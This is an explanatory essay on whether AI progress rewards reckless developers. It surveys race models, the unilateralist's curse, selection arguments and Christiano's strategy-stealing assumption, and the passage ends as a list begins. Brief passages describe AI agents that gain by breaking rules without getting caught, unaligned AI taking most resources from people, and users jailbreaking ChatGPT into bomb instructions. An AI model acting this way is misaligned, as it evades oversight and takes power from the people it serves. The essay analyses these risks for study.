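# Do AI capabilities favour reckless developers by giving them resources sooner?

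## The claim, where it comes from and the steps it needs

Companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how much speed they will give up to find and reduce risks. Some writers on AI risk think that advances in AI favour the developers that give up the least. On this view, a developer that hurries gets money, computing power and political influence before its more careful rivals, and can use them to pull further ahead. Progress in AI would then tend to move power towards the people least fit to hold it, even if nobody means harm. Other writers reply that careful developers can gather resources just as well, that hurrying brings little lasting advantage, or that speed can itself be the responsible choice.

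The dispute concerns capability technology, which makes its owners better at reaching whatever goals they have without improving their choice of goals. For example, a model that writes software works as well for a swindler as for a hospital. "Resources" covers money, computing power, staff, data and political influence, all of which can serve many ends.

### Leong's argument

Chris Leong makes this claim in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, an essay published in October 2024 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI. Leong argues that capability technology "differentially benefits irresponsible & unwise actors" because racing ahead recklessly increases a developer's access to resources, whereas responsible and wise actors "need time to figure out how to act wisely". Better AI helps careful developers too, but Leong claims that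 it helps irresponsible and unwise ones more.

Leong offers no evidence for the line, which is reasonable for an essay written as a bullet-point outline. It is the fourth of his five points against trying to set off an "intelligence explosion", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. His other points are that capabilities inevitably spread, that attackers have the advantage over defenders, that this spread most likely leads to an arms race, and that governments cannot adapt at the speed AI moves. His remedy is "wisdom technology", which would help people judge, plan and coordinate well.

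Two of those neighbouring points affect how strong a conclusion the line can support. Leong expects capabilities to spread through open-source releases, published research and espionage. If they spread easily, a lead gained through haste should be short. He concludes instead that the spread levels the field and forces everyone to keep racing to stay in front. Both could be true, but then a hasty developer stays in front only as long as it keeps hurrying, which is a smaller advantage than a permanent lead. Leong also expects reckless and unwise actors to use their political influence to push society into unwise policies. That could make their advantage last longer, because a law or a public contract may well outlive the technical lead that made it possible.

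When Leong posted the essay on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, he described it as half of an entry that won third prize in an AI Impacts competition. He planned a fuller version titled "Artificial Intelligence/Capabilities as Potentially Fatal Mistake. Artificial Wisdom as Antidote". His later writing focuses more on the remedy. In one short post, he explains why he turned to "wise AI advisors", meaning AI systems trained to give wise advice. He begins with how broad AI's effects are and the many ways they could go well or badly.

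In another comment Leong links to the outline again and names two criticisms that "deeply worry" him. One is that it was a great plan for November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and so presumably comes too late. The other is that work on wisdom might also be a key bottleneck for capabilities, in which case a developer who made AI wiser would also give reckless developers a more capable tool.

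### Older versions of the idea

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper. He thought people probably could not stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but could still influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps their order. He therefore advised slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce hazards from other technologies. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, reprints the passage and comments on it line by line.

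Most of that passage classifies technologies, but at one point Bostrom also distinguishes between their owners. He wrote that developments that help attack and defence equally are neutral for security unless they come from "countries we identify as responsible", in which case they are an advantage to the extent that they widen those countries' lead over potential enemies. So he already allowed that the same technology can be good or bad depending on who has it first. He did not ask whether responsible owners were likely to be first, and Leong's line is in effect a reason to doubt that they would be.

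Nielsen mainly worries that people cannot agree on which technologies belong on which list. A missile shield protects the country that has it, but may also tempt that country to strike first. In 2002, Bostrom put superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help with other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree. Leong's division between capability and wisdom has the same problem, because a system that gives good strategic advice to a careful ministry could probably do the same for a reckless one.

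Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technologies to knowledge. Their "differential intellectual progress" means putting risk-reducing intellectual progress ahead of the risk-increasing kind. For AI, this means work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety should outpace work on capability. Brian Tomasik took this up in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He comes closest to Leong's claim in a passage on what he calls "selective reflectiveness". If the people pursuing fast breakthroughs keep up their pace while everyone else slows down to think, he argues, things could turn out worse than before, because the more careful people would be less likely to win the race.

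Tomasik identified the effect but gave it little weight. He considered a case in which the United States slowed its technological growth and China did not. He guessed that any loss from China's gain would be very small compared with the harm that faster technology might do to the whole planet, partly because most non-military technology crosses borders anyway. He was writing about national growth in general, years before a few companies were spending fortunes on rival AI models, so his guess does not directly apply to them. But it shows that one can accept the mechanism and still think the overall pace matters far more than who is ahead.

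Tomasik also argues that wisdom takes calendar time. If people in the Middle Ages had developed technology fast enough to reach the verge of general AI, he argues, their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but not by as much as they did over the centuries that actually passed. He concedes exceptions such as the internet, which spread wisdom faster by making Wikipedia possible. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI accelerates its own development, society by default will not have time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. This would affect everyone, but it would presumably do the most harm to actors who had planned to use the time for deliberation and testing.

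### Reckless, unwise and careful actors

Leong says he groups irresponsible and unwise actors together for simplicity, since responsibility and wisdom "don't always line up". The two faults should be distinguished because they need different remedies. A reckless actor sees a risk and accepts it, often because others would bear much of the harm, while an unwise actor misjudges the risk or its own interests and would act differently if it understood them.

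Suppose two companies are each about to release a model that has a one-in-fifty chance of helping somebody cause a disaster. The reckless company knows the odds and goes ahead because it will keep all of the revenue and pay for only a small part of the damage. The unwise company has convinced itself that there is no risk. The two releases look the same to an outsider, but good evidence of the danger would stop only the unwise company, whereas a large enough fine might stop both.

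A careful actor gives up some speed or income to find and reduce risks. It can do this without being wise, for example by spending six months guarding against the wrong danger. A company can also be strict about biological weapons while neglecting the security of its own computers, so "careful" and "reckless" describe conduct better than they describe whole organisations.

Malicious actors are a different problem, and Leong also names them separately. Capability technology helps a terrorist group by making attacks easier. The group does not need to be first to market, and evidence about the danger would not deter it. The dispute about haste mainly concerns AI companies and states, nearly all of which would prefer that nothing went wrong.

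### Where care takes time

Developers make a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, in stages. In pretraining, they first feed enormous amounts of text and other data to a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values, and adjust those values until the network is good at predicting what comes next. This takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as fixing faulty code, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and further training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Staff, and sometimes outside experts, test the model for dangerous abilities and for ways around its safeguards. Finally, the company releases the model, usually by selling access over the internet.

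A developer can take precautions at any stage. It may filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data, check whether reinforcement learning has rewarded cheating, keep testing until it understands a worrying result, or give a few customers access before the rest. Some of this happens alongside other work without delaying it, but other precautions cause delay, as when a training run stops while engineers investigate or a finished model is held back from sale. Safety experiments also use chips that could have been training the next model.

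Leong's phrase about time "to figure out how to act wisely" covers deciding what the organisation ought to do with a model as well as testing it. A board can argue about long-term strategy for a year while training runs continue. Reflection slows a developer only if the developer holds something back until the reflection ends, which a wise one might well do.

### The four steps

Getting from "racing increases access to resources" to "reckless actors benefit most" requires four assumptions: caution slows developers down, being ahead brings resources, the resulting advantage lasts or grows, and accidents and rivals do not take it away. The claim fails if any of these is false. If each were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the claim would be about 41 per cent likely (0.8⁴). They are probably not independent. If AI progress became very fast, for example, leads might grow while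 regulators had less time to react, so two of the assumptions would be true or false together.

Suppose a hasty developer needs twelve months for each new generation of models, while a careful rival needs fifteen because it adds three months of testing and repair. The rival finishes its first generation three months behind the hasty developer, its second six months behind and its fourth a year behind.

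All of that depends on the three months. They are the safety cost, meaning the time, money or performance that a developer gives up for caution, which the literature also calls the "safety tax" or "alignment tax". If most of the testing can run in parallel, or if it catches faults that would later have delayed the hasty developer just as long, the two developers arrive together and the hasty one gains nothing. The first step is therefore to establish how much time and money caution takes.

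The claim also requires that releasing early brings a developer more resources. For three months the hasty developer sells the best model on the market, and it can spend the fees on chips and salaries. Investors and engineers may also prefer to join the leading company. But customers may wait for a supplier they trust, or may not need the best model, and an early product may earn less than it cost to develop. We can test this step by comparing how much money and influence careful and less careful companies have gained.

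Even if AI capabilities do give reckless developers resources sooner, whether that advantage lasts depends on the catch-up lag, the time a follower needs to match what the leader could do at an earlier date. If the careful developer learns enough from its rival's products to save three months on every generation after the first, the gap stays at three months. If the hasty developer instead spends its early income on chips that shorten its own cycle, the gap widens faster, and recursive self-improvement would widen it faster still. Some technical leads last. Nielsen points to ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and thinks that others might need well over a decade to replicate its position. To know how far that example applies to AI, we would need evidence on whether a head start in AI grows, holds or fades. Even a lead that fades can matter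 if the developer uses it to do something irreversible first.

Lastly, the claim requires that the hasty developer keep the resources it gains. Because it skipped the checks, it should have more accidents, which may bring lawsuits, lost customers or an order to stop. Rivals may also copy or steal its models, or lobby against it. Accidents protect careful developers only if the damage falls on whoever caused them. A disaster that discredited the whole industry would take resources from careful developers as well, and a large enough one would leave nobody alive to use them. The companies' records show how much accidents and regulators have hurt the firms responsible, and the evidence on catch-up shows how much rivals can take back.

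All four assumptions could hold without settling which developers are reckless. Leong expects an arms race to force developers to hurry. If a careful company drops its tests because a competitor has, it is being reckless in response to competition, and more responsible managers would change little. If recklessness is instead a lasting trait of certain companies and governments, who is ahead matters a great deal.

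## The view that recklessness and misjudgement are rewarded

A reckless developer can profit from a gamble whose expected damage exceeds its gain, because the developer cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn a company $1 billion but carries a 2 per cent chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, twice the gain, so a company that counted all of it would wait. But a company worth $10 billion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is at most $200 million, and releasing early leaves it about $800 million better off on average. There is a 98 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong, in which case the reckless company has $1 billion more to spend on chips and staff than a careful one that waited.

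Waiting costs a careful company more when it has rivals, because its customers can buy from them instead. Game theorists study this pressure with race models, mathematical games in which competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed.

### One race for one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a model that later researchers have often built on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.

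The maximum µ therefore sets how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 5, the gap in ability between two teams can be up to five times what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If µ is 0.1, ability hardly matters and the least cautious team almost always wins.

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

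Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, because it gets s if it wins and s(1 − e) if an equally safe rival does. The cut therefore gains it εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and those wins are now slightly more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

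s = µ/(en),

and if µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Both would do better at s = 1, where each would still win half the time with no risk of disaster. But either team could then gain by cutting its safety a little, and the other would follow. With five teams, the safety level falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

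Knowledge changes the calculation. If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everybody knows everything, the strongest team needs only to discourage the second, and it chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability, again up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

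| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Giving capability more weight always lowers the risk, as does reducing enmity. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, for example, the formulas give a 3 per cent risk with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

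Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know about each other's capabilities. A team that sees a rival close behind knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Without that information, it has less reason to make the cut. This result may depend on the race being a single event. According to the survey of race models in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep choosing how fast to go, and find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. That seems plausible, since it is hard for a firm to reward a rival for slowing down if it cannot see whether the rival has done so.

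The model is a better explanation of why everyone cuts corners than of why reckless teams would win. All the teams in it have the same enmity and the same attitude to risk, so none is reckless by temperament. When teams know their own capability, the weakest take the most risks, but the most capable team always wins, even though it takes the most precautions.

Testing Leong's claim requires a case where one team is more careful than the other. The report does not include one, but we can work it out from the report's rules. Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 know nothing about capabilities, and one always keeps s = 1. If the other chooses safety level s, it wins with probability 1 − s²/2, so its expected payoff is s(1 − s²/2). That payoff is highest when s is about 0.82, and the less careful team then wins two races in three.

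So the careful team loses more often, as Leong argues. But the chance of disaster is only about 12 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when both teams race. The careful team's expected payoff is 1/3, compared with 1/4 if it raced. It is therefore better off holding back, even though its rival gets most of the power, provided the rival can see that it will not cut safety. Otherwise, the rival would keep cutting safety to protect itself.

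Fear of disaster restrains the teams here, because a disaster is worth nothing to any of them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this restraint can fail between states. If a state expects to suffer the same catastrophe whether it or its rival builds the dangerous system, the catastrophe cancels out when it compares going first with going second, leaving only the disadvantage of coming second.

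### Income along the way

Nobody in Armstrong's model earns anything until the race is over, which leaves out the early resources on which Leong's claim depends. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, put them back. Their developers compete over many rounds and sell intermediate products as they go. In each round they share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a safety cost c. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1 (s now stands for speed, no longer for safety). With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a developer's income per round is:

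| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

The result in these models that most directly supports Leong's view is that unsafe play earns more in every round, whatever the rival does. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe developer earns 2.4 per round and the safe one earns 0.6, so after ten rounds they have 24 and 6 to spend. Part of the difference is market share, since the unsafe developer is faster and takes 60 per cent of sales. The rest is what the safe developer spends on safety.

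Two unsafe developers also earn more than two safe ones, because the market is the same size either way and neither pays for safety. So far developers have no reason to be careful, but Han and colleagues add two.

The payoffs also depend on the chance p that somebody exposes the unsafe work, in which case nobody uses the product and the developer earns nothing that round. Against a safe rival, unsafe play brings in 2.4(1 − p) on average and safe play brings in 1, so unsafe play earns less once p exceeds about 0.58. Against an unsafe rival, the threshold is about 0.43, because a safe developer gets the whole market whenever its rival is exposed. A fine equal to a round's unsafe income of 2.4 would lower the threshold against a safe rival to about 0.29.

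The other is an accident, in which a developer loses everything it has earned. This happens with probability p_r to a developer that is unsafe in every round, and with half that probability to one that is unsafe in half the rounds. To see which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that tend to imitate whoever earns more. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round.

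The outcome depends mostly on how long the race lasts. Whoever completes all the rounds first wins a final prize, B. If B is 10,000 and the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the 4 per round from the market, so speed almost entirely decides the outcome. Two safe developers would then do better than two unsafe ones if p_r is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent at this speed. But imitation leads developers to act safely only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent. The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, so the unsafe developer's total share is three times as large.

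Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. In that range, developers would be better off if all of them were safe, but each drifts towards unsafe work. They are careful without any rules when the risk is higher, and when it is lower, rules do harm by slowing down development that is worth the risk. Adding competitors widens the range in which regulation helps. The upper limit rises to 94 per cent with five developers, because a larger group is more likely to include one that will develop unsafely and win.

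Retaliating by copying a rival's last move supports cooperation in many repeated games, but it does not preserve safety in a short race because the unsafe developer gains a decisive head start in the first round.

The results change when the race lasts a million rounds, because the final prize is then worth only 0.01 per round and current income matters more. Safe and conditionally safe developers do well unless accidents and detection are both unlikely. With the figures above and no inspection, developers who imitate one another tend to become conditionally safe once the accident risk passes 25 per cent, although as a group they would earn more from unsafe work until the risk reaches 50 per cent. Between those two levels, Han and colleagues think governments should encourage risk-taking and monitor less.

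That advice depends on their measure of welfare, which is the average of the developers' own payoffs. In one extension an accident can hurt rival developers too, but they never count people outside the race. If a company's model helped someone start an epidemic, the harm to the victims would be left out. Including it would lower the risk at which regulation begins to help, probably by a lot, because few people would accept anything like a 30 per cent chance of serious harm for the sake of faster products. The finding that regulation can do harm is sound for setbacks that hurt mainly the developer, such as a product that fails and has to be withdrawn.

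*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe developers can slow an unsafe rival down, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or speed a safe one up by sharing staff and knowledge. Either action also slows the developer that takes it. Punishment that stops the unsafe developer completely makes safety prevail wherever safety is better for the group, but punishment can also suppress useful innovation where the risk is low, a problem that rewards avoid. Since then, researchers have had people and language models play such races, as in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

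### Misjudgement without bad intentions

All these developers know the odds. Unwise ones misjudge them, and may go ahead with a dangerous project as a result.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show how this can happen even in a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each of N actors can carry out a project alone, and each estimates its value with some random error. If the project is in fact harmful and each actor has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

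P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe. The chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With ten developers it is 65 per cent. This can happen even if no developer is greedy or biased towards optimism, and the group's average judgement may be excellent, because the most optimistic developer determines whether the project goes ahead.

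Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced them, but one person's misjudgement was enough for rabbits to become the country's most hated pest.

The formula assumes that the actors err independently. AI developers read the same research, hire from the same universities and often run similar tests, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance that anyone proceeds would stay at 10 per cent however many developers there were, but they would all proceed together. The true figure for five developers is presumably between 10 and 41 per cent.

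A bigger problem for Leong's claim is that the curse concerns who acts and implies little about who profits. Bostrom and colleagues compare it with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. That bidder bears the loss from its own mistake. A developer that overestimates demand and builds too many data centres likewise loses resources. But a developer that misjudges a danger can still profit, because it collects the revenue from sales while other people bear most of the harm.

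The remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose could make this worse if only some developers follow it. They advise each actor to ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it a bad idea, and to require a higher estimate before acting. In their example, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, an actor should require an estimated value above 0.54 when two actors could proceed and above 1 when four could. Wise developers would adopt the rule and turn down more projects, and unwise developers, who would not adopt it, could take up those projects.

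The curse also applies when any one party can prevent something that requires everyone's cooperation. An industry-wide pause works only if every leading developer joins, so a single developer that thinks the pause is unnecessary can end it.

### When overconfidence pays

Unwise actors can also benefit directly from their mistakes. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2009) model two rivals deciding whether to claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that rival gains r. If both do, each loses c and the stronger also gains r. Each judges the other's strength with some error, and may also misjudge its own.

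Suppose two companies are considering a market worth 4, and a contest over it costs each of them 1. A company that enters the contest gains 3 if it wins and loses 1 if it is beaten. Because neither company can see exactly how strong the other is, both will sometimes enter a contest they lose, or stay out of one they would have won and miss a gain of 3. A company that overrates itself makes the smaller mistake more often and the larger one less often. It also picks up some markets that a stronger but more cautious rival never claims.

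Johnson and Fowler find that if errors come in one fixed size, overconfidence takes over the whole population when r/c, the ratio of the prize to the cost of a contest, is above 3/2. The threshold drops to about 0.7 with normally distributed errors, which they think more realistic, and to about 0.45 if the winner of a contest bears only a fifth of the full cost. When the prize is small compared with the cost, underconfidence is favoured instead. With normal errors, accurate self-assessment is the only stable outcome at just one exact ratio. More uncertainty about rivals makes a larger bias advantageous, and Johnson and Fowler expect overconfidence to be especially common with novel or complex technologies.

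Frontier AI seems to fit the model, since the prize is enormous and developers are very uncertain about what rivals can do. But the model concerns confidence in one's own strength, which is different from confidence that a product is safe. A company could overrate its chances of winning a market and still test its AI systems thoroughly.

The cost c also includes only the contestants' own losses. If a developer expected to suffer badly from a disaster it caused, c would be large and caution could be the better strategy. If outsiders would suffer most of the harm, c stays small and the bias remains an advantage, as with the company in the opening example that could not lose more than it was worth. Johnson and Fowler also warn that a once-helpful bias can become harmful when the costs of competing rise.

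### Selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition can favour bad traits without anyone choosing them. He names three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires genes, so AI systems meet them if developers make different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy the successful designs.

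Hendrycks focuses mainly on the AI systems themselves. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that is told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better for its owner, and other owners will copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) extends the argument to technology in general, claiming that selection spreads the fitter products whether their effects are good or bad.

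The same reasoning applies to the companies. If reckless and careful developers start with equal resources, and the reckless ones double theirs every year while the careful ones grow by 60 per cent, the reckless developers will hold about 75 per cent of the total after five years. This holds whether they accept the risks knowingly or have never noticed them, so selection favours unwise developers as much as reckless ones.

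Accidents can cancel reckless developers' advantage. If each one has a 20 per cent chance per year of a ruinous accident, the reckless group grows by 60 per cent a year on average (2 × 0.8 = 1.6), as fast as the careful group. If the risk is 10 per cent, the reckless developers still end up with about 64 per cent of the resources, although two-fifths of them have gone bankrupt. But an accident that ruins everyone leaves each group's share unchanged.

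Hendrycks supports his argument with the history of AI, in which he says developers repeatedly gave up understanding and control for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its reasoning is much harder to follow. Language models then acquired abilities that their makers had not planned, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

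This is good evidence that the field as a whole preferred performance to transparency, but much weaker evidence that reckless developers beat careful ones, because careful developers adopted the same methods. Hendrycks acknowledges commercial reasons to make models safer but judges that performance has outweighed them. That could change if customers began to insist on reliability. Selection also works best on large populations over many generations, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so luck or a single good manager may matter more than any general tendency.

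### If caution is cheap or winning pays little

Both race models assume that safety slows a developer down, and the risk in Armstrong's model depends heavily on how much. If full safety slowed a team only half as much, its score would be c − s/2. This is equivalent to doubling µ, because multiplying every score by two leaves the order of the teams unchanged. For two hostile teams that start at µ = 1, the chance of disaster would then fall from 50 per cent to zero if no team knows any capability, and from 67 to 42 per cent if every team knows all capabilities. If precautions did not slow development, every team would take all of them.

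A small speed advantage matters more in Han's short race, because the faster developer takes the whole prize. If unsafe work were only 1 per cent faster, developers imitating one another would still end up working safely only if the accident risk exceeded about 67 per cent. Reducing the burden of safety would help little until the speed difference disappeared. These two results suggest that a small safety burden matters most where the market or the technology gives the first developer everything.

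The more luck affects technological progress, the less racing improves a country's chance of winning. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that races takes a safety level of 0.85 instead of 1, and a parameter σ measures how unpredictable that progress is. Under the model's formula, if one of two evenly matched countries races, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 per cent when σ is 0.1, but only to 54 per cent when σ is 1.

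*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. It predicts a race to the minimum level of safety if work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) slows the growth of capability. If that work speeds up capability instead, a selfish developer would take more care, and one that misjudged this and skipped the work would fall behind. Measuring how safety work affects capability therefore matters more to Leong's claim than refining these game-theoretic models.

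Recklessness is also rewarded only if winning is better than losing. In Armstrong's model, enmity (e) represents this difference, and at e = 0 every team chooses complete safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows how companies could deliberately reduce the difference through a windfall clause, in which a developer promises in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. If all the competitors sign, winning becomes less attractive and losing less bad.

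In their version, pledging a share τ of the prize multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d measures, on the same scale as e, how much the companies dislike the donations. If two fully hostile companies pledge half the prize and d is 0.4, their effective enmity falls to 0.625. With µ = 1 and all capabilities known, the chance of disaster drops from 67 to about 49 per cent. Bova and colleagues find that companies are often better off signing, and have the most reason to sign when the competition is most dangerous. But the winner has to keep its promise after it has become very powerful, and other companies may doubt that it will.

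The unsafe developer would keep some of its advantage even if the final prize were worth less. In Han's payoff table, it earns four times as much as its careful rival in every round, even without a final prize. That advantage would disappear only if customers preferred the safer product, or if accidents and penalties cost the unsafe developer more than it saved.

Risk can also make racing less appealing if competitors expect to keep dealing with each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete stop to full speed. While the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Higher risk, faster safety research and more patient firms all favour a slower pace. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Strategic Preemption* that a shared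 catastrophe cancels out. The results probably differ because a firm in a continuing game can make its restraint depend on its rival's, so slowing down can reduce the danger instead of only changing who causes it. But racing can remain an equilibrium when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, because neither firm gains by slowing down if it expects the other to keep going.

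## The view that careful actors can gather resources now and decide later

A careful developer can collect money, chips and staff before deciding what it will ultimately use them for. This is the most direct reply to Leong's point that wise actors need time. If the developer gathers resources that would serve almost any goal, it can leave the hard questions until later and still have plenty of them to act on the answers.

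Later writers mostly argue about the version of this idea that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). It concerns people competing with unaligned AI, whose aims differ from its makers'. Christiano assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equally good one. If so, a careful company should also be able to match a reckless one of the same size.

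The name comes from a mathematical proof that the second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a strategy that always wins. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy as if playing second, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. The first player would do this without copying the opponent's actual moves. Similarly, people only need access to whatever method led the AI to its plan, and Christiano does not expect them to copy the AI's moves.

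### Why a majority should keep its share

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. If the people split into 99 equal groups, and each group gathers resources as effectively as the AI does, the AI and each group should end up with equal shares on average. People would then still have 99 per cent on average.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares the two sides to investors. An investor whose money grows more slowly than a rival's will end up with almost none of the total, but can avoid this by buying whatever the rival buys.

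Christiano took the 99 per cent argument from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her games, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a fixed prize among the players, treating them all alike. The division may also depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows. Taylor shows that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k. With k = 100, a coalition of 99 per cent of the players can secure an expected share of at least 99 per cent of the prize.

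To prove it, she divides the majority into k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing coalition, and lets any leftover players do as they like. Each group independently chooses its actions the same way the opponents do. Because the rules treat everyone alike, all k groups, including the opponents, expect equal shares, so the opponents can expect at most 1/k. The majority needs to know something about how the minority plays, but it doesn't need to be better coordinated than the minority.

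Smaller majorities get less protection. A coalition with 60 per cent of the players has room for only one group the size of its opponents, so the theorem guarantees it just half the prize. A reply to Taylor's post points out that no better guarantee is possible. Suppose five people each choose red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, which the smaller group divides equally. Two partners who choose different colours will always profit at the expense of the other three. Those three lose $3 in total if they all choose blue, and 50 cents in total if one of them chooses red.

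A minority has no guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, every player names a number, and those who name the most popular one share the prize. A majority can pick a number at random and have all its members name it. If there are 1,000 numbers to choose from, a side with 49 per cent of the players can then expect at most a thousandth of the prize.

This matters for Leong's question because careful developers may not be the majority. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised a similar doubt in a comment on Christiano's post. He agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99 per cent of resources and were not fighting each other would probably keep those resources. But he was unsure how the world would reach that point, because in the scenarios that usually worry him, people fail to solve alignment and AI systems end up with most of the resources.

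### Why the resources have to be flexible

The people in Christiano's argument do not yet know what they want in the long run, so they need what he calls "flexible influence", which they can direct later. Money is a good example because its owner can still change their mind about how to spend it, while a factory that makes only one product is less flexible.

Taylor had already considered how an AI could gather resources for someone who is undecided. In *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, she imagines that the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and that people disagree about which. Some buy solar panels that absorb green light and others buy panels for blue. If 60 per cent of everyone's panels are for green light, an undecided owner can put 60 per cent of their budget into green-light panels and 40 per cent into blue. If they own a tenth of all the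 panels, they will then produce a tenth of the energy whichever colour the sun turns.

The owner would do better by guessing the colour correctly, but does not fall behind anyone by waiting. Likewise, an AI developer that did not know whether chips or data would matter more could divide its budget as its competitors do. It would have to find out roughly how they divide theirs, and it would copy any mistake they all made.

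The same post admits that no resource is equally useful for every goal. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, raised a related danger when commenting on Christiano's argument. An AI might use up things that people will later want to get things useful mainly to itself, and people who copied its strategy might discover their real goals too late. He then decided the objection did not apply, because Christiano meant the strategy only for an interim period before anyone used most of the universe's resources.

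### Eleven ways the assumption can fail

Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, and most of his post is a list of ways it could fail:

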